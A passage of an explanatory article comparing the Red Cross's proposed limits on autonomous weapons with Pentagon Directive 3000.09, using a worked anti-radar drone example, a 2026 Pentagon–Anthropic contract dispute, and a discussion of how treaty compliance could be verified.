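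The paper would limit targets to "military objectives by nature", objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army may lawfully attack other objects because of how the enemy uses them, but that use can end. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians again by the time of the strike. Earlier drafts of the experts' text included this limit. The ICRC's main complaints were the limit's removal and the absence of a ban on targeting people, but it still considered the July draft good enough to begin negotiations.

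### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it bans no category of target. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator.

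Pentagon rules require senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before forces receive them. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent, though lawyers must still examine the weapon. Sari (2026), a law professor, still cites the version of the rules dated 25 January 2023, so the Pentagon had apparently not replaced it by the time of his paper.

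A dispute in February 2026 showed how much discretion this leaves. Anthropic, whose AI model had planned two of Perseverance's drives, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it wanted neither but insisted on a contract that allowed every lawful use. When they couldn't agree, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

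Anthropic's main objection was that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The phrase "every lawful use" would not have excluded them, because no American law bans them and the directive lets senior officials approve them. A ban in a supplier's contract would have covered only that supplier's software, and the Pentagon can buy from another company.

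### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose a commander launches several anti-radar drones with the order "destroy air-defence radars in this 20 km square within two hours". The square covers 400 square kilometres. A lorry driving at 50 kilometres an hour can cross it in 24 minutes, so many of the vehicles inside it could be different ones before the two hours are up.

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force, such as a list of radar signals. This order gives the drones such a profile but identifies no particular radar, so they are autonomous weapons under the September definition.

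The Red Cross's rules would allow this type of target, since military radars are military by nature. The ban on attacking people wouldn't apply, because a radar signal triggers the attack, although the crew might well die in it. The order sets an area and a time but no limit on how many radars the drones may destroy. The commander would have to add that limit and make sure somebody could call the drones off.

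She would also have to consider what else is in the square. Suppose it contains five air-defence radars, and each drone's receiver has a 90 per cent chance of recognising one and a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any other transmitter for one. In a desert with 20 other transmitters, the drones would attack 4.5 radars and 0.2 wrong targets on average, so about 4 per cent of their attacks would be mistakes. Near a port with 200 other transmitters, they would attack the same number of radars but two wrong targets on average, so about 31 per cent of their attacks would be mistakes. The effects of the same drones under the same order would be much less acceptable near the port.

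Under the directive, senior officials would first have to approve the drones after proper tests. If they did, the commander could order the attack in either place, as long as she judged it lawful. A good commander would refuse to use these drones near the port, and American forces have to obey the laws of war regardless of the directive. But the directive sets no maximum area or time and doesn't list permitted targets.

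Changing the order makes the two sets of rules easier to compare.

| Order | Red Cross's proposal | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radars in an empty desert | Allowed with a limit on the number of attacks and a way to stop them | Allowed after senior review |
| The same radars in a town | Forbidden while civilians are there | Allowed after senior review if the commander judges it lawful |
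| Lorries carrying ammunition | Forbidden, because a lorry isn't military by nature | Allowed after senior review |
| Armed men | Forbidden | No outright ban, but senior officials would have to approve the weapon |
| Missiles approaching a warship, with a person supervising | Allowed | Allowed without senior review |

The Red Cross gives no figures for area or duration, so a government could accept its rules and still argue that 400 square kilometres is reasonable. Cutting the square's sides to 10 kilometres and the search to 30 minutes would reduce both the area and the time to a quarter. The commander would then have a sixteenth as much to account for, measured in square kilometres multiplied by hours. The drones would also find fewer radars, which is a military disadvantage.

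Existing law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. In an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Sari asks what this duty requires when a machine selects the target. A commander who sends drones to attack radars can verify that her list of target signals contains only military ones, but she can't verify each radar because she doesn't know which ones the drones will find. If checking the list is enough, her order could be lawful over a large area. If each object must be checked, the drones would have to do it themselves or wait for a person, which jamming may make impossible.

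### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that they could reduce harm to civilians. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers national guidelines. This position is partly reasonable, because an army that sends a drone to attack civilians breaks the law whether or not the drone chose them, and a new rule that only repeated this would add little.

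The law gives little guidance on how much a commander may leave undecided. It requires her to distinguish soldiers from civilians and take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether she may let a weapon search for two hours or two days. Austria's delegate warned that differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. An army that expects its enemy's weapons to search for days has a reason to let its own do the same. A shared limit could reduce the disadvantage of restraint, and the ICRC thinks it would also spare manufacturers expensive redesigns.

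The directive can't provide this assurance because it binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. But American officials already have to review weapons under it, while the Geneva experts will work until 2028 on a text that may never become binding.

A treaty could also disadvantage the countries that obey it. If Ukraine gave up drones that find their own targets and Russia kept them, Russian jamming would become more effective. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Supporters can reply that a treaty without the major powers might still limit exports and make these weapons less respectable, as the landmine treaty did for mines. But those effects would do little to protect a country at war with a nonmember.

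The ban on weapons aimed at people seems to have the strongest case. It would restrict armies less than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because they could still attack radars and missiles without a live link to an operator. It also covers the situations that software is worst at recognising, such as surrender. But armies would give up a military advantage, since infantry assaults are among the attacks that Ukraine's drone crews most want to stop.

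### Checking whether anyone complies

Governments would find it hard to trust a treaty that nobody could verify, and inspectors can't tell from a drone's exterior whether its software waits for human approval. Showing them the software could reveal how to jam or deceive the drone. Türkiye said in Geneva that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

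The definition based on capability would help inspectors a little, because they would need to show only that a drone could attack without approval, not which setting its crew had used. But a software update could add that ability after the inspection.

Limits on the order are probably easier to check than limits on the software. The commander chooses the area, duration and types of target before launch, so her headquarters can keep a copy of the order that survives even if the drone destroys its own memory. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep records of each attack and protect them with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. An army could give the code to an international body at the time and keep the record secret. If somebody later alleged an unlawful attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the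 code.

The code would show that nobody had changed the record since the army submitted it, but not that the record was true or that the army had submitted one for every attack. Investigators would still need wreckage, witnesses and perhaps captured drones, which are easier to get after a war than during it.

Some arms treaties have no inspections, and their results have varied widely. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. A 1995 CCW protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, and no army is known to have used them widely since. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas jamming gives them a strong reason to want drones that find their own targets.
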